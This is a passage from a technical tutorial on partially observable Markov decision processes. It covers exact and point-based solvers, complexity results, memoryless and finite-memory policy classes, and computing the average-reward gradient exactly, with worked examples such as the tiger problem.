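maximise δ subject to Σ_i b(i) α(i) ≥ δ + Σ_i b(i) α′(i) for every other vector α′,

where b must be a valid probability distribution. If the largest δ is zero or less, the solver discards α.

Pruning only after the full backup requires building every combination first. Incremental pruning avoids this by handling one observation at a time. For each action, it combines the vectors for the first two observations, prunes the result, combines what remains with the vectors for the third, prunes again, and so on. With 5 observations and 100 vectors for each, building everything at once would give 10 billion combinations per action, while the first incremental step gives 10,000. *Incremental Pruning* (Cassandra, Littman and Zhang,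 2013; first published in 1997) shows that the pruned set never shrinks as the method adds observations, so no intermediate set is larger than the final one.

The final set of vectors can still be enormous. Even when a backup starts and ends with few vectors, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find them quickly. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, an algorithm that always did so would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt.

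### What exact solvers managed

Cassandra and colleagues tested several exact methods on nine problems with 4 to 16 states. These are some of the results for their fastest general method, a variant of incremental pruning, on a workstation of the time:

| Problem | States | Observations | Steps planned | Vectors left | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8 | 5 | 7 | 481 | 146 |
| Network | 7 | 2 | 14 | 438 | 723 |
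| Aircraft identification | 12 | 5 | 4 | 258 | 166 |
| Grid maze | 11 | 6 | 8 | 436 | 157 |
| Grid maze with an observation for every state | 11 | 11 | 367 | 4 | 23 |

The two mazes have the same numbers of states and actions. In the first, the solver had 436 vectors after 8 steps. In the second, which has as many observations as states, it planned 367 steps ahead and needed only 4 vectors.

Faster computers only modestly extend how far ahead one can plan. Planning 9 steps ahead on the shuttle problem instead of 7 increased the time from 146 seconds to 46 minutes, a factor of more than 4 per step. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster could plan about five steps further in the same time.

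The witness algorithm, an exact method, builds up the set of vectors by searching for beliefs where the current set gives too low a value. Kaelbling and colleagues, who developed it, reported in 1998 that it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. For a navigation problem with 89 states, they used an approximate method and obtained a very good solution. *Planning with Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proposes four ways to speed up incremental pruning, but concludes that exact algorithms alone are unlikely to solve large problems.

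When there is no last step, the optimal value function may have infinitely many linear pieces, so repeated backups may approach it without ever reaching it. In the discounted tiger problem, however, the structure of the solution stops changing after 56 backups. The resulting policy is to listen until the tiger has sounded from one side twice more often than from the other, then open the opposite door. An agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is can follow this policy without computing beliefs, using only five memory states, one for each value of the difference from −2 to 2. The policy is therefore a finite-state controller. If listening is only 65 percent reliable, the required difference rises to five.

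Eric Hansen's policy iteration, published in 1998, works on such controllers directly. It evaluates a controller by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each pair of memory state and hidden state. The solution gives one alpha-vector per memory state. The algorithm then performs an exact backup and uses the new vectors to change, add or remove memory states. This usually takes far fewer rounds than repeated backups alone, but every round still includes an exact backup, which can greatly increase the number of vectors.

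Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013), in *My Brain is Full*, implemented Hansen's algorithm and ran it on ten small test problems. On the larger ones, it either ran past their two-hour limit or failed because of numerical errors. On one maze, they let it run for about 40 hours and then stopped it. Their implementation was probably not the best possible, since Hansen had better linear programming software. Still, the maze has an optimal policy that needs only one bit of memory, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) point out in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Exact dynamic programming can therefore take a very long time to find even a very simple solution.

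### What the hardness theorems rule out

Better software could not remove the difficulty entirely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that deciding whether some policy earns at least a given total reward over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, when the model is written out as tables and the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the model. This means that the problem is PSPACE-hard and that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it. A program can search the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, which takes little memory but exponential time.

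The proof turns a logical formula into a POMDP. The formula is made of clauses such as "x is true or z is false", all of which must hold. At the start, one clause is chosen at random, and this choice is the hidden state. The agent then sets some of the variables, while the others are set at random and the agent observes their values. The agent is penalized if the chosen clause turns out false. Since it does not know which clause was chosen, it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if it can satisfy every clause, whatever values the randomly set variables take. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

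When there is no last step, the problem can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this for several problems, including deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, note that in general no algorithm can even approximate the best probability of reaching the goal.

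An example by Asadi and colleagues shows that a best policy may not exist. The agent sees nothing and can either wait or commit. Suppose that each wait has a one-half chance of turning on a hidden switch, which then stays on. Committing leads to the goal if the switch is on and to a dead end if it is off. After k waits the agent succeeds with probability 1 − 2^−k, so it can always improve its chances by waiting once more, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal.

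With discounting, a long enough finite plan can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, because rewards in the distant future count for so little. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, planning 104 steps ahead is enough to come within 0.1 of the optimum, though computing 104 exact backups may be infeasible in practice. Whether the optimal value reaches an exact threshold remains undecidable.

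Could a fast algorithm at least guarantee a fixed fraction of the best reward? Lusena and colleagues proved that over a finite horizon, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every POMDP unless P = PSPACE, even if the fraction is 1 percent. The argument is short. If the best policy earns more than zero, then a policy that earns at least 1 percent as much also earns more than zero. A fast approximation would therefore reveal whether any policy has a positive reward, and that question is already PSPACE-hard. (Limiting the agent's memory lowers the complexity, but the problem generally remains NP-hard.)

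Because these are worst-case results, an algorithm may still be fast and nearly optimal on most problems people care about. The finite-horizon results also depend on P and PSPACE being different, which nobody has proved. Lusena and colleagues conclude that testing may be the most appropriate way to judge an approximation method.

### Planning only at selected beliefs

An exact backup finds the best plan for every belief, including many that the agent will never hold. Point-based solvers run the backup only at a finite set B of sampled beliefs. For each belief in B and each action, the solver selects the old vector that is best at the belief each observation would lead to. It combines these vectors into one new vector per action and keeps the one that is best at the original belief. The solver doesn't have to build every combination of old vectors, and the new set never has more vectors than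 B has beliefs.

Suppose a point-based solver for the tiger problem uses only three beliefs, with q equal to 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. After two backups it has two of the five vectors in the table above, (−2, −2) and (7.35, −16.85). These give the exact values at the sampled beliefs, but at q = 0.15, which is not in the sample, they give −2 when the true value is 3.72. The error is an underestimate because each vector is the value of a plan that the agent could carry out. A solver that starts from a low enough estimate therefore always has a lower bound on the optimal value.

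Pineau and colleagues alternate these backups with rounds that add new beliefs, in an algorithm called point-based value iteration (PBVI). The user can stop it at any time and use the current policy. They prove that the error is at most

(R_max − R_min) δ_B / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. The quantity δ_B is the greatest distance from any belief the agent could reach to the nearest belief in B, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Nearby beliefs have similar values, so each backup adds only a small error, and discounting keeps the total finite.

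The bound proves that dense enough sampling makes the error as small as desired, but it is usually too loose to certify a particular answer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, no policy can earn more than 20 in total discounted reward. If every reachable belief is within 0.1 of a sampled one, the bound on the error is 40, which is uninformative because it is twice that maximum. Lowering the bound to 1 would require reducing that distance to 0.0025.

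Performance therefore depends heavily on which beliefs are chosen. Picking them at random from the whole space works reasonably well below about 20 states and poorly above 100. Simulating actions and observations from the agent's initial belief works better, because the sample then contains only beliefs that can occur. Pineau and colleagues used such methods to handle problems with about 1,000 states, roughly ten times as many as earlier methods could.

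Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), in *SARSOP*, narrowed the search further, to beliefs that the agent would reach under an optimal policy. That policy isn't known in advance, so their solver approximates this set of beliefs and refines the approximation as it runs. It keeps both upper and lower bounds on the optimal value. A simple way to get an upper bound is to assume that the agent will see the state from now on and average the values in the visible-state table, weighted by the belief. If, at a given belief, the upper bound for one action falls below the lower bound for another, the first action cannot be optimal there, and the solver can ignore everything that would follow it.

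At the starting belief, the current policy falls short of optimal by at most the gap between the two bounds. This limit is often far more informative than the general error formula because it is specific to the problem being solved. It does not contradict the hardness theorems, since nobody can guarantee in advance how long the gap will take to close. The same bounds can also be used to evaluate policies trained by other methods.

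The best point-based solvers can handle problems with hundreds of states in seconds and some with up to 100,000 states in a reasonable time. They have more difficulty when the agent must take many actions before it receives any reward, because the number of beliefs it could reach grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also need a complete model of the problem.

Online planners go further and plan only for the agent's current belief. Before each action, the planner simulates many possible futures, builds a search tree from them and picks the action with the best estimated value. After the next observation, it updates the belief and searches again. Because the planner works with sampled states, its running time does not depend directly on the number of states. In 2010, Silver and Veness used such a planner, POMCP, on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states. However,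 the agent has to search before every move, and it may miss a good plan if the search is too short.

### Problems with helpful structure

Some classes of POMDP are provably easier. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) classifies finite-horizon problems by what the agent can observe. It also considers an agent that does not know which of several models is correct and tries to maximize its worst-case reward.

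| What the agent observes | One known model | Several possible models |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The full state at random times, otherwise nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| A fixed observation for each state, with no randomness in the moves | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| No restriction | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

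With one model, the third row is easier than the general problem because the agent only has to remember the last state it saw, when it saw it, and the current time. A policy of this kind is short enough to write down and check in polynomial time. With several models, remembering these three things is no longer enough, because the agent may also learn from its observations which model is correct. The problem is then not easy even when the state is fully visible.

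NP-complete problems are probably easier than PSPACE-complete ones, but the best known algorithms for them still take exponential time in the worst case. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a faster algorithm for POMDPs with informative observations, meaning that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the resulting observation probabilities differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. Old observations then soon stop mattering, so a short window of recent actions and observations is enough for a nearly optimal policy. The algorithm finds such a policy in quasipolynomial time.

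The corridor robot does not meet this condition because it gets the same observation whether it is sure it is in the north corridor or sure it is in the south one. If both corridors had signs and the camera read them correctly 80 percent of the time, the condition would hold with a fraction of 0.6.

Planning can be much easier if a slightly suboptimal policy is acceptable. Bovy and colleagues prove that exact planning remains PSPACE-hard even if the agent has a one-half chance of seeing the true state at every step, provided that it can receive partial information the rest of the time. Such observations are informative in the sense of Golowich and colleagues, so near-optimal planning takes only quasipolynomial time. The hardness proof relies on the possibility that the state stays hidden throughout the run, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵ over 50 steps.

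## Choosing the class of policies to search

When exact planning would take too long, or there is no model to plan with, the usual alternative is to search only within a fixed class of policies. The class limits how much reward the agent can earn, and classes differ mainly in how much of the past the agent can remember.

### From one observation to a learned memory

A memoryless policy stores a table with one set of action probabilities for each observation. With |O| observations and |A| actions, it has |O|(|A| − 1) free parameters, because the probabilities in each set sum to 1. Running the policy takes little computation, and an engineer can read the whole table. But the policy has to use the same action probabilities in any two situations that produce the same observation.

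A window policy bases each action on the last k observations and usually the actions between them. Programmers who train agents on video games call this frame stacking. A window is enough when everything relevant happened recently, as in the corridor robot's rule of turning right after a failed left turn. It works badly when the agent must remember something for a long time. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a corridor shows the robot which way to turn at the far end, ten steps later. The window then has to cover 11 observations, and the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length.

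A finite-state controller can record the sign's direction with two memory states, one for "left" and one for "right". At each step it uses its memory state and the current observation to choose an action and the next memory state. Controllers can also represent rules that no window can. In the tiger problem, the optimal controller tracks how many more times the tiger has sounded from one side than from the other. Suppose the sounds alternate between left and right for longer than the window, and then two come from the right in a row. The right side is now ahead by one or by two, depending on the first sound, which is no longer in the window. The agent should listen again if the lead is one and open the left door if it is two.

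Such long alternations are rare, so a policy with a long window loses little performance. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* cites a 2008 proof by Yu and Bertsekas that deterministic policies with a long enough window can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

A recurrent neural network replaces the list of memory states with a vector of numbers, and learns the function that updates the vector after each observation. With enough units it can imitate any finite-state controller. The designer doesn't have to choose the number of memory states. Similar histories also tend to produce similar vectors, so the network can respond sensibly to a history that did not occur in training, but its memory is hard to interpret.

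The table compares the number of parameters for a problem with 10 observations and 4 actions:

| Policy class | Free parameters | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | \|O\|(\|A\| − 1) | | 30 |
| Last k observations and the actions between them | \|O\|^k \|A\|^(k−1) (\|A\| − 1) | k = 3 | 48,000 |
| Controller with m memory states | m\|O\|(m\|A\| − 1) | m = 5 | 950 |
| Simple recurrent network with h units | h(h + \|O\| + \|A\| + 1) + \|A\|(h + 1) | h = 32 | 1,636 |

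These figures assume a separate probability for every entry, except in the network. If there are too many observations for a table, a formula or neural network can compute the probabilities from features of the observation, so the number of parameters no longer depends on |O|.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) treats windows, controllers and beliefs as kinds of agent state, meaning any summary of the past that the agent can update from the summary's previous value, the last action and the new observation. The agent loses nothing by relying on the summary if, for every action, the summary predicts the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. Beliefs meet this condition. Windows and small controllers usually don't, but the agent can update them without a model, whereas updating a belief requires the transition and observation probabilities.

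### A controller is a memoryless policy on a larger problem

Suppose a controller is in memory state m while the world is in state i. Let μ_{u,n}(θ, (y, m)) be the probability that, after observation y, it takes action u and moves to memory state n. The probability that the pair (i, m) changes to (j, n) is

p_{(i,m),(j,n)}(θ) = Σ_y Σ_u ν_y(i) μ_{u,n}(θ, (y, m)) p_ij(u).

This is the formula for a memoryless policy with larger sets of states, observations and actions. The state is (i, m), the observation is (y, m), and the action is (u, n), which means "do u and remember n". The agent always sees its own memory, while i stays hidden. As Lusena and colleagues point out, a controller with a fixed number of memory states is therefore a memoryless policy for the enlarged POMDP.

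Everything that holds for memoryless policies then holds for controllers too, including the equations for the stationary distribution and average reward. But the chain is larger, because its states are pairs of a hidden state and a memory state. With 100 hidden states and 5 memory states, it has 500 pairs, and solving a linear system of that size takes about 125 times as many operations as for 100 states.

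A recurrent network's memory can take a continuous range of values, so it has no such finite chain. The designer generally has to estimate the network's average reward from runs.

### Two states that look alike

Singh and colleagues' example with two look-alike states separates the effects of randomness and memory. Action A is correct in state 1, and action B is correct in state 2. With the reward size R set to 1, a correct action earns 1 and switches the state, while a wrong one loses 1 and leaves the agent in place.

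A memoryless policy has one parameter, the probability p of choosing A. The agent leaves state 1 with probability p and state 2 with probability 1 − p. In the long run it moves from 1 to 2 as often as from 2 to 1, so

π(1) p = π(2)(1 − p), which gives π(1) = 1 − p and π(2) = p.

The more often the agent chooses A, the more time it spends in the state where A is wrong. Its expected reward per step is 2p − 1 in state 1 and 1 − 2p in state 2, and the average is

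η = (1 − p)(2p − 1) + p(1 − 2p) = −(2p − 1)².

Choosing A 90 percent of the time earns −0.64, and no memoryless policy does better than the fair coin, which earns 0. The agent has to toss the coin again at every step. If it tossed once and kept to the result, it would follow one of the two deterministic policies and earn −1.

With two memory states, the agent can alternate between A and B. If its first action is right, it earns +1 at every step. If its first action is wrong, it loses 1 and stays where it is, so its next action is right and it earns +1 from then on. Either way its average reward is 1, as high as if it could see the state.

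Randomness therefore recovers 1 of the 2 points per step that a deterministic memoryless policy loses, and one bit of memory recovers both. That bit can store the last action, because the agent is always in state 2 after A and in state 1 after B. Past observations would not help, however many the agent stored, because they are all the same.

### How much randomness a policy needs

An agent that sees the state never needs to randomise, and the form of the reward function helps explain why. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, prove that discounted reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. When only the action probabilities for one observation vary, both polynomials have degree at most the number of states that can produce that observation.

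When only one state can produce an observation, the degree is 1. A ratio such as (a + bp)/(c + dp) then only rises, only falls or stays constant as the policy shifts from one action to another, so one of the two pure actions is at least as good as any mixture. With two look-alike states the degree can be 2, which allows a peak in between. Average reward has such a peak in both small examples: −(2p − 1)² peaks at p = 1/2, and the corridor robot's x/(1 + x), with x = 2θ(1 − θ), peaks at θ = 1/2.

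Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, limit how much randomness a memoryless policy needs. An observation is ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. If |U| observations are ambiguous, some best memoryless policy has at most |U|(|A| − 1) free probabilities and is deterministic after every other observation. They also construct problems that need this much randomness. According to Müller and Montúfar's review of later results, a best policy never has to mix more actions after an observation than there are states that can produce it.

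These limits can shrink the search. In a test maze used by Montúfar and colleagues, the agent has 4 actions and 10 possible observations, 2 of them ambiguous. A full memoryless policy has 30 free parameters, but at least one optimal policy needs only 6 free probabilities. Because the agent doesn't know in advance which observations are ambiguous, the researchers used GPOMDP to train policy families of different sizes. A family with 23 parameters learned faster than the full one, while families with 2 and 11 parameters were too limited to do well. The test covered one maze with five runs per family, so it is only weak evidence that smaller families learn faster in general.

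Giving the policy a clock can also remove the need for randomness. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps and the policy may use a different table at each one. Each probability then applies at only one step, so the expected total is linear in the probabilities for one step and one observation if everything else stays fixed. Replacing those probabilities with the best single action therefore never lowers the expected total. Repeating this for every step and observation turns any stochastic policy into a deterministic one that is at least as good. In the look-alike example, the deterministic rule "A on odd steps, B on even steps" earns 1 per step in the long run.

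Sinha and Mahajan prove the same for discounted reward with no last step, and give an example where a clock helps far more than randomness. The agent walks along an endless row of cells and sees only which of two colours its cell has. One action is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, and the other action is correct in all other cells. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell forward, while a mistake gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the first cell. An agent with a clock always knows where it is, so it never makes a mistake. With γ = 0.9 it earns a discounted total of 10, while the best deterministic memoryless policy earns about 4. Their simulations suggest that randomising adds almost nothing to this.

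A memoryless agent can sometimes use randomness in place of a clock, though. In the example by Asadi and colleagues where the agent can wait for a hidden switch or commit, a good plan is to wait many times and then commit. A deterministic memoryless agent can't do this, because it either waits forever or commits at once. A randomized one that commits with a small probability ε at each step succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01 that is 98 percent, but the agent takes 100 steps on average to commit.

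### What doing without memory costs in practice

The look-alike example shows that the loss from having no memory can be large, but not how large it usually is. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, measured this loss on 28 standard test problems, most of them with fewer than 20 states. They computed the best memoryless policy over 20 steps, allowing the policy to change from step to step.

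They used integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. For each step, let x(i) be the probability of state i and x(i, y, u) the probability of state i, observation y and action u together. Let d(y, u) be 1 if the policy chooses u after y, and 0 otherwise. These must satisfy

x(i, y, u) = d(y, u) ν_y(i) x(i),

which is awkward because it multiplies two unknowns. But since d is always 0 or 1, three linear conditions have the same effect:

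x(i, y, u) ≤ ν_y(i) x(i), x(i, y, u) ≤ d(y, u), and x(i, y, u) ≥ ν_y(i) x(i) + d(y, u) − 1.

If d is 0, the second condition forces x(i, y, u) to be zero. If d is 1, the first and third force it to equal ν_y(i) x(i). A commercial solver found a provably best policy within an hour for 24 of the 28 problems, and came within 1 percent of the best for the other four. On most problems, the solver took longer with the original equation, which contains the product.

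If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the program also gives an upper bound on the best reward achievable with full memory. This bound alone is no better than assuming that the agent can see the state, so Cohen and Parmentier added further constraints to tighten it.

Some of their results are:

| Problem | States | Shortfall from the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification | 12 | 0.0% |
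| Shuttle | 8 | 7.7% |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 8.2% |
| Grid maze (4×3) | 11 | 26.2% |
| Network | 7 | 36.0% |
| Painting | 4 | 63.7% |
| Tiger | 2 | 122.2% |

The best memoryless policy was within 20 percent of the upper bound on 20 of the 28 problems, though Cohen and Parmentier put the share at 60 percent in their summary. The gap between the best memoryless policy and the best policy with memory is often smaller, because the latter may also fall short of the bound.

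Tiger is the worst case, although it has only two states. The agent needs to combine several unreliable sounds before it acts, which a memoryless policy cannot do. The best memoryless policy therefore listens at every step and loses 1 each time. The shortfall exceeds 100 percent because this policy's total reward is negative while the upper bound is positive. The controller with five memory states earns about 1.1 per step.

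*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* takes these results as a reason to doubt that stochastic memoryless policies generally beat deterministic ones. The benchmark can't settle that question because every policy in it can depend on the time step, and randomness never helps such policies. A policy that uses the same table at every step may still need randomness, as the example of the look-alike states proves. The measured losses might also have been larger if the policies couldn't depend on the time step.

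A memoryless policy that performs poorly on its own can still be useful inside a planner. Cohen and Parmentier tested an agent that tracks its belief and chooses each action as if its later decisions would be memoryless. After the next observation, it updates the belief and plans again. On most of the test problems, the agent did at least as well as the point-based solver SARSOP, and each decision took about half a second or less.

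Adding memory states to a controller can't lower its best possible reward, and stops raising it once there are enough for an optimal policy. Lusena and colleagues ran local search, simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm 100 times each on ten small problems, and found that the searches were still more likely to find an optimal policy when the controller had more memory than that policy required. Each search also took longer, so the designer has to weigh a few long searches against many short ones.

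Memory can also shorten the agent's route without changing whether it reaches the goal. In an example from *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a finite-memory controller needs about half as many steps on average as a memoryless policy.

### Why the restricted search is still hard

Limiting the policy makes the problem easier, but seldom easy. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, compare several classes. In each case the question is whether some policy in the class reaches a given target for discounted reward, with no last step:

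| Policy class | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One action, repeated forever | Polynomial time |
| One set of action probabilities, used at every step | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Deterministic memoryless | NP-complete |
| Deterministic controller of limited size | NP-complete |
| Stochastic memoryless, or stochastic controller of limited size | NP-hard, in PSPACE |

Deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy achieves at least a given reward is in NP, because such a policy has a short description and solving one linear system gives its reward. Without a restriction on memory, the same question is undecidable. Even with the restriction, there are |A|^|O| deterministic memoryless policies, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

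Vlassis and colleagues show that stochastic policies are hard to optimise even when the agent observes nothing. Their proof uses a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some pairs. Each point has three neighbours. Each point is both a state and an action, and choosing a point always takes the agent there. The agent incurs a cost when it chooses its current point or one of that point's neighbours. Since it observes and remembers nothing, it can only draw points at random from one fixed distribution. Its best policy is to draw evenly from the largest set of points with no lines between them. If that set has k points, the agent incurs the cost on only 1/k of its steps after the first. The size of the largest such set can therefore be calculated from the lowest achievable cost, and finding that size is a standard NP-hard problem.

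Nobody knows whether the stochastic problem is in NP. One obstacle is that the best probabilities may be irrational, so it may be impossible to write down the exact policy and check it. In another construction by Vlassis and colleagues, the best probabilities depend on square roots of the costs. Deciding whether the policy meets a target then amounts to deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. The sum and the whole number can be extremely close, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell them apart.

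Problems of this kind belong to a class called the existential theory of the reals. It contains every problem that can be translated, in polynomial time, into the question of whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. For the look-alike states, asking whether a memoryless policy can earn at least −0.01 per step becomes asking whether some p between 0 and 1 satisfies −(2p − 1)² ≥ −0.01. Any p from 0.45 to 0.55 does. In larger problems the unknowns also include quantities such as the share of time spent in each state, and the equations multiply these by the policy's probabilities.

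The class lies between NP and PSPACE, and whether it equals NP is a major open question. Asadi and colleagues report that deciding whether a policy with a fixed amount of memory can reach a goal with at least a given probability is complete for this class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. This holds even for memoryless policies. They prove that the problem is NP-complete if the question is only whether the probability can come arbitrarily close to 1.

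*Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) connects the search for a randomised controller to a problem in software verification. In that problem, a Markov chain's transition probabilities P(θ) depend on unknown parameters θ, and the task is to find parameter values for which the chain meets a specification. The two tasks are equivalent, so the same software can do both. In the paper's experiments, this software performed comparably to well-known POMDP solvers.

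With a fixed number of steps and a clock, deterministic controllers are enough again, and Bovy and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete. If the agent doesn't know which of several models is correct and wants the best worst-case reward, randomizing can improve the result even with a clock, and the problem is in general complete for the existential theory of the reals. More memory can then make planning easier. When the agent sees nothing, some best policy picks one of a few fixed action sequences at random and follows it to the end. A controller with at least as many memory states as models can store which sequence it picked, and the problem is again NP-complete.

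Lusena and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best deterministic memoryless policy's reward for every POMDP. In *Open Problem*, Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) asked for a method that finds the best stochastic memoryless policy, exactly or approximately, perhaps under mild conditions. Müller and Montúfar have since rewritten this search as optimizing a linear objective under polynomial constraints, and used it to solve a navigation problem on a grid.

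Practical methods usually aim for steady improvement instead. Policy iteration no longer guarantees this when the state is hidden, but *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* restores the guarantee for deterministic policies with a clock by changing the actions for only one time step at a time. Each change affects how likely each state is at later steps and how much future reward the agent can expect at earlier ones, so the algorithm updates these quantities before moving to the next step. The expected reward never falls, and the algorithm stops when no change at a single step would raise it, although changing several steps together might still do so. Gradient ascent also aims for steady improvement, but it works with stochastic policies and adjusts all the probabilities a little at a time.

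## Computing the gradient exactly from a model

A designer who knows the model can compute the gradient of average reward exactly by linear algebra if the number of states is manageable. This works even when the agent cannot see the state, because the calculation uses only the Markov chain that the policy produces, and this chain has the same form in an MDP and a POMDP. For a finite-state controller, each state of the chain is a pair of a hidden state and a memory state.

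### From the stationary distribution to the gradient

Average reward is η = π′r. If the rewards do not depend on the parameters, η can change only because the agent spends its time differently, so

∇η = ∇π′ r.

(With several parameters, each equation here stands for one equation per parameter.) To find ∇π, Baxter and Bartlett start from the equation that defines the stationary distribution, π′P = π′, and differentiate both sides. The product rule gives ∇π′P + π′∇P = ∇π′, or

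∇π′(I − P) = π′∇P,

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side is easy to compute, and the obvious next step would be to multiply by the inverse of I − P. But I − P has no inverse. Each row of P sums to 1, so each row of I − P sums to 0, and multiplying I − P by e, a column of ones, gives zero. No inverse could turn that zero back into e.

The equation therefore has too many solutions. Because π′(I − P) = 0, adding any multiple of π′ to one solution gives another. What the equation leaves out is that the shares of time always sum to 1, so their changes must sum to 0, which means ∇π′e = 0. It follows that ∇π′eπ′ = 0, where eπ′ is the square matrix with π′ in every row. Adding this zero to the left-hand side gives

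∇π′(I − P + eπ′) = π′∇P.

The new matrix does have an inverse. Suppose it turned some column v into zero. Multiplying by π′ on the left shows that π′v = 0, and therefore (I − P)v = 0 as well. When the chain has a single stationary distribution, only columns with the same number in every entry satisfy the second equation, and π′v = 0 forces that number to be zero. The gradient is therefore

∇η = π′∇P [I − P + eπ′]⁻¹ r.

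The hidden state affects only ∇P. Differentiating the formula for the chain's transition probabilities gives

∇p_ij(θ) = Σ_y Σ_u ν_y(i) ∇μ_u(θ, y) p_ij(u),

so a parameter that changes the response to observation y affects every state that can produce y.

### What the formula measures

Let h be the column [I − P + eπ′]⁻¹ r. Multiplying out the matrix shows that h satisfies

h(i) = r(i) − η + Σ_j p_ij(θ) h(j),

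which is the equation for relative values in policy iteration. The only difference is that h now averages η in the long run, instead of being zero in a reference state. This does not affect the gradient, because each row of ∇P sums to zero and cancels any constant. Written out, the gradient is

∇η = Σ_i π(i) Σ_j ∇p_ij(θ) h(j).

For each state, the gradient formula multiplies the time the agent spends there by the rate at which changing the parameter increases the average value of the next state. Policy iteration uses nearly the same formula to compute the gain from a new policy, but weights each state by the time the agent spends there under the new policy. For a very small change in the policy, the two sets of weights are equal.

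For the corridor robot, the formula adds the contributions of two corridors that look alike. When the robot turns left with probability 0.9, its relative values are −0.17 in the north corridor and −1.53 in the south corridor, with the dock as the reference. Turning left more often would help in the north, where the robot spends 8 percent of its time, and this contributes +0.014 to the gradient. It would hurt in the south, where the robot spends 76 percent of its time, contributing −1.163. The total is −1.15, which matches the slope found earlier by differentiating η directly. A robot that could tell the corridors apart would have a separate parameter for each, so it could learn to turn left more often in the north and less often in the south.

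With n states, the calculation requires solving two linear systems of n equations, one for π and one for h. Each takes about n³ operations. Every parameter uses the same π and h, so the number of systems does not grow with the number of parameters. Each parameter adds only a weighted sum over the transitions it affects.

### A switching example

A chain with two states gives a matrix small enough to invert by hand. State 1 gives no reward and state 2 gives a reward of 1. Action a moves the chain from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.1 and subtracts 0.3 from the reward each time the agent uses it. Action b moves the chain from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.1 and subtracts nothing. Otherwise the chain stays where it is. For example, state 2 could be a working machine and action a could be paying for maintenance. The agent receives the same observation in both states, so a memoryless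 policy has only one parameter, the probability p of choosing a.

The chain moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.1p, and back with probability 0.1(1 − p). In the long run it makes both moves equally often, so π(1) = 1 − p and π(2) = p. The agent earns p from being in state 2 and pays 0.3p for using a, which gives

η = p − 0.3p = 0.7p.

The gradient should therefore be 0.7 for every p. At p = 0.5, the matrices are

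| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| I − P | 0.05, −0.05 | −0.05, 0.05 |
| I − P + eπ′ | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| [I − P + eπ′]⁻¹ | 5.5, −4.5 | −4.5, 5.5 |
| ∇P | −0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, 0.1 |

The determinant of I − P is 0.05 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0, so it has no inverse. The determinant of the corrected matrix is 0.55² − 0.45² = 0.1.

Because the cost depends on the action, the expected reward in each state depends on p. Baxter and Bartlett handle this by averaging the reward over the policy's actions, which here gives r̄ = (−0.3p, 1 − 0.3p), or (−0.15, 0.85) at p = 0.5. The product rule then adds a second term to the gradient:

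∇η = ∇π′ r̄ + π′∇r̄.

For the first term, multiplying the inverse by r̄ gives h = (−4.65, 5.35), so starting in state 2 is worth 10 more than starting in state 1. This makes sense because the advantage starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each step, which adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Since π′∇P = (−0.1, 0.1), the first term is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The second term is −0.3, the direct effect of the cost, because the agent incurs it more often in both states as p rises. The total is 0.7, as expected.

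### When the exact gradient is worth computing

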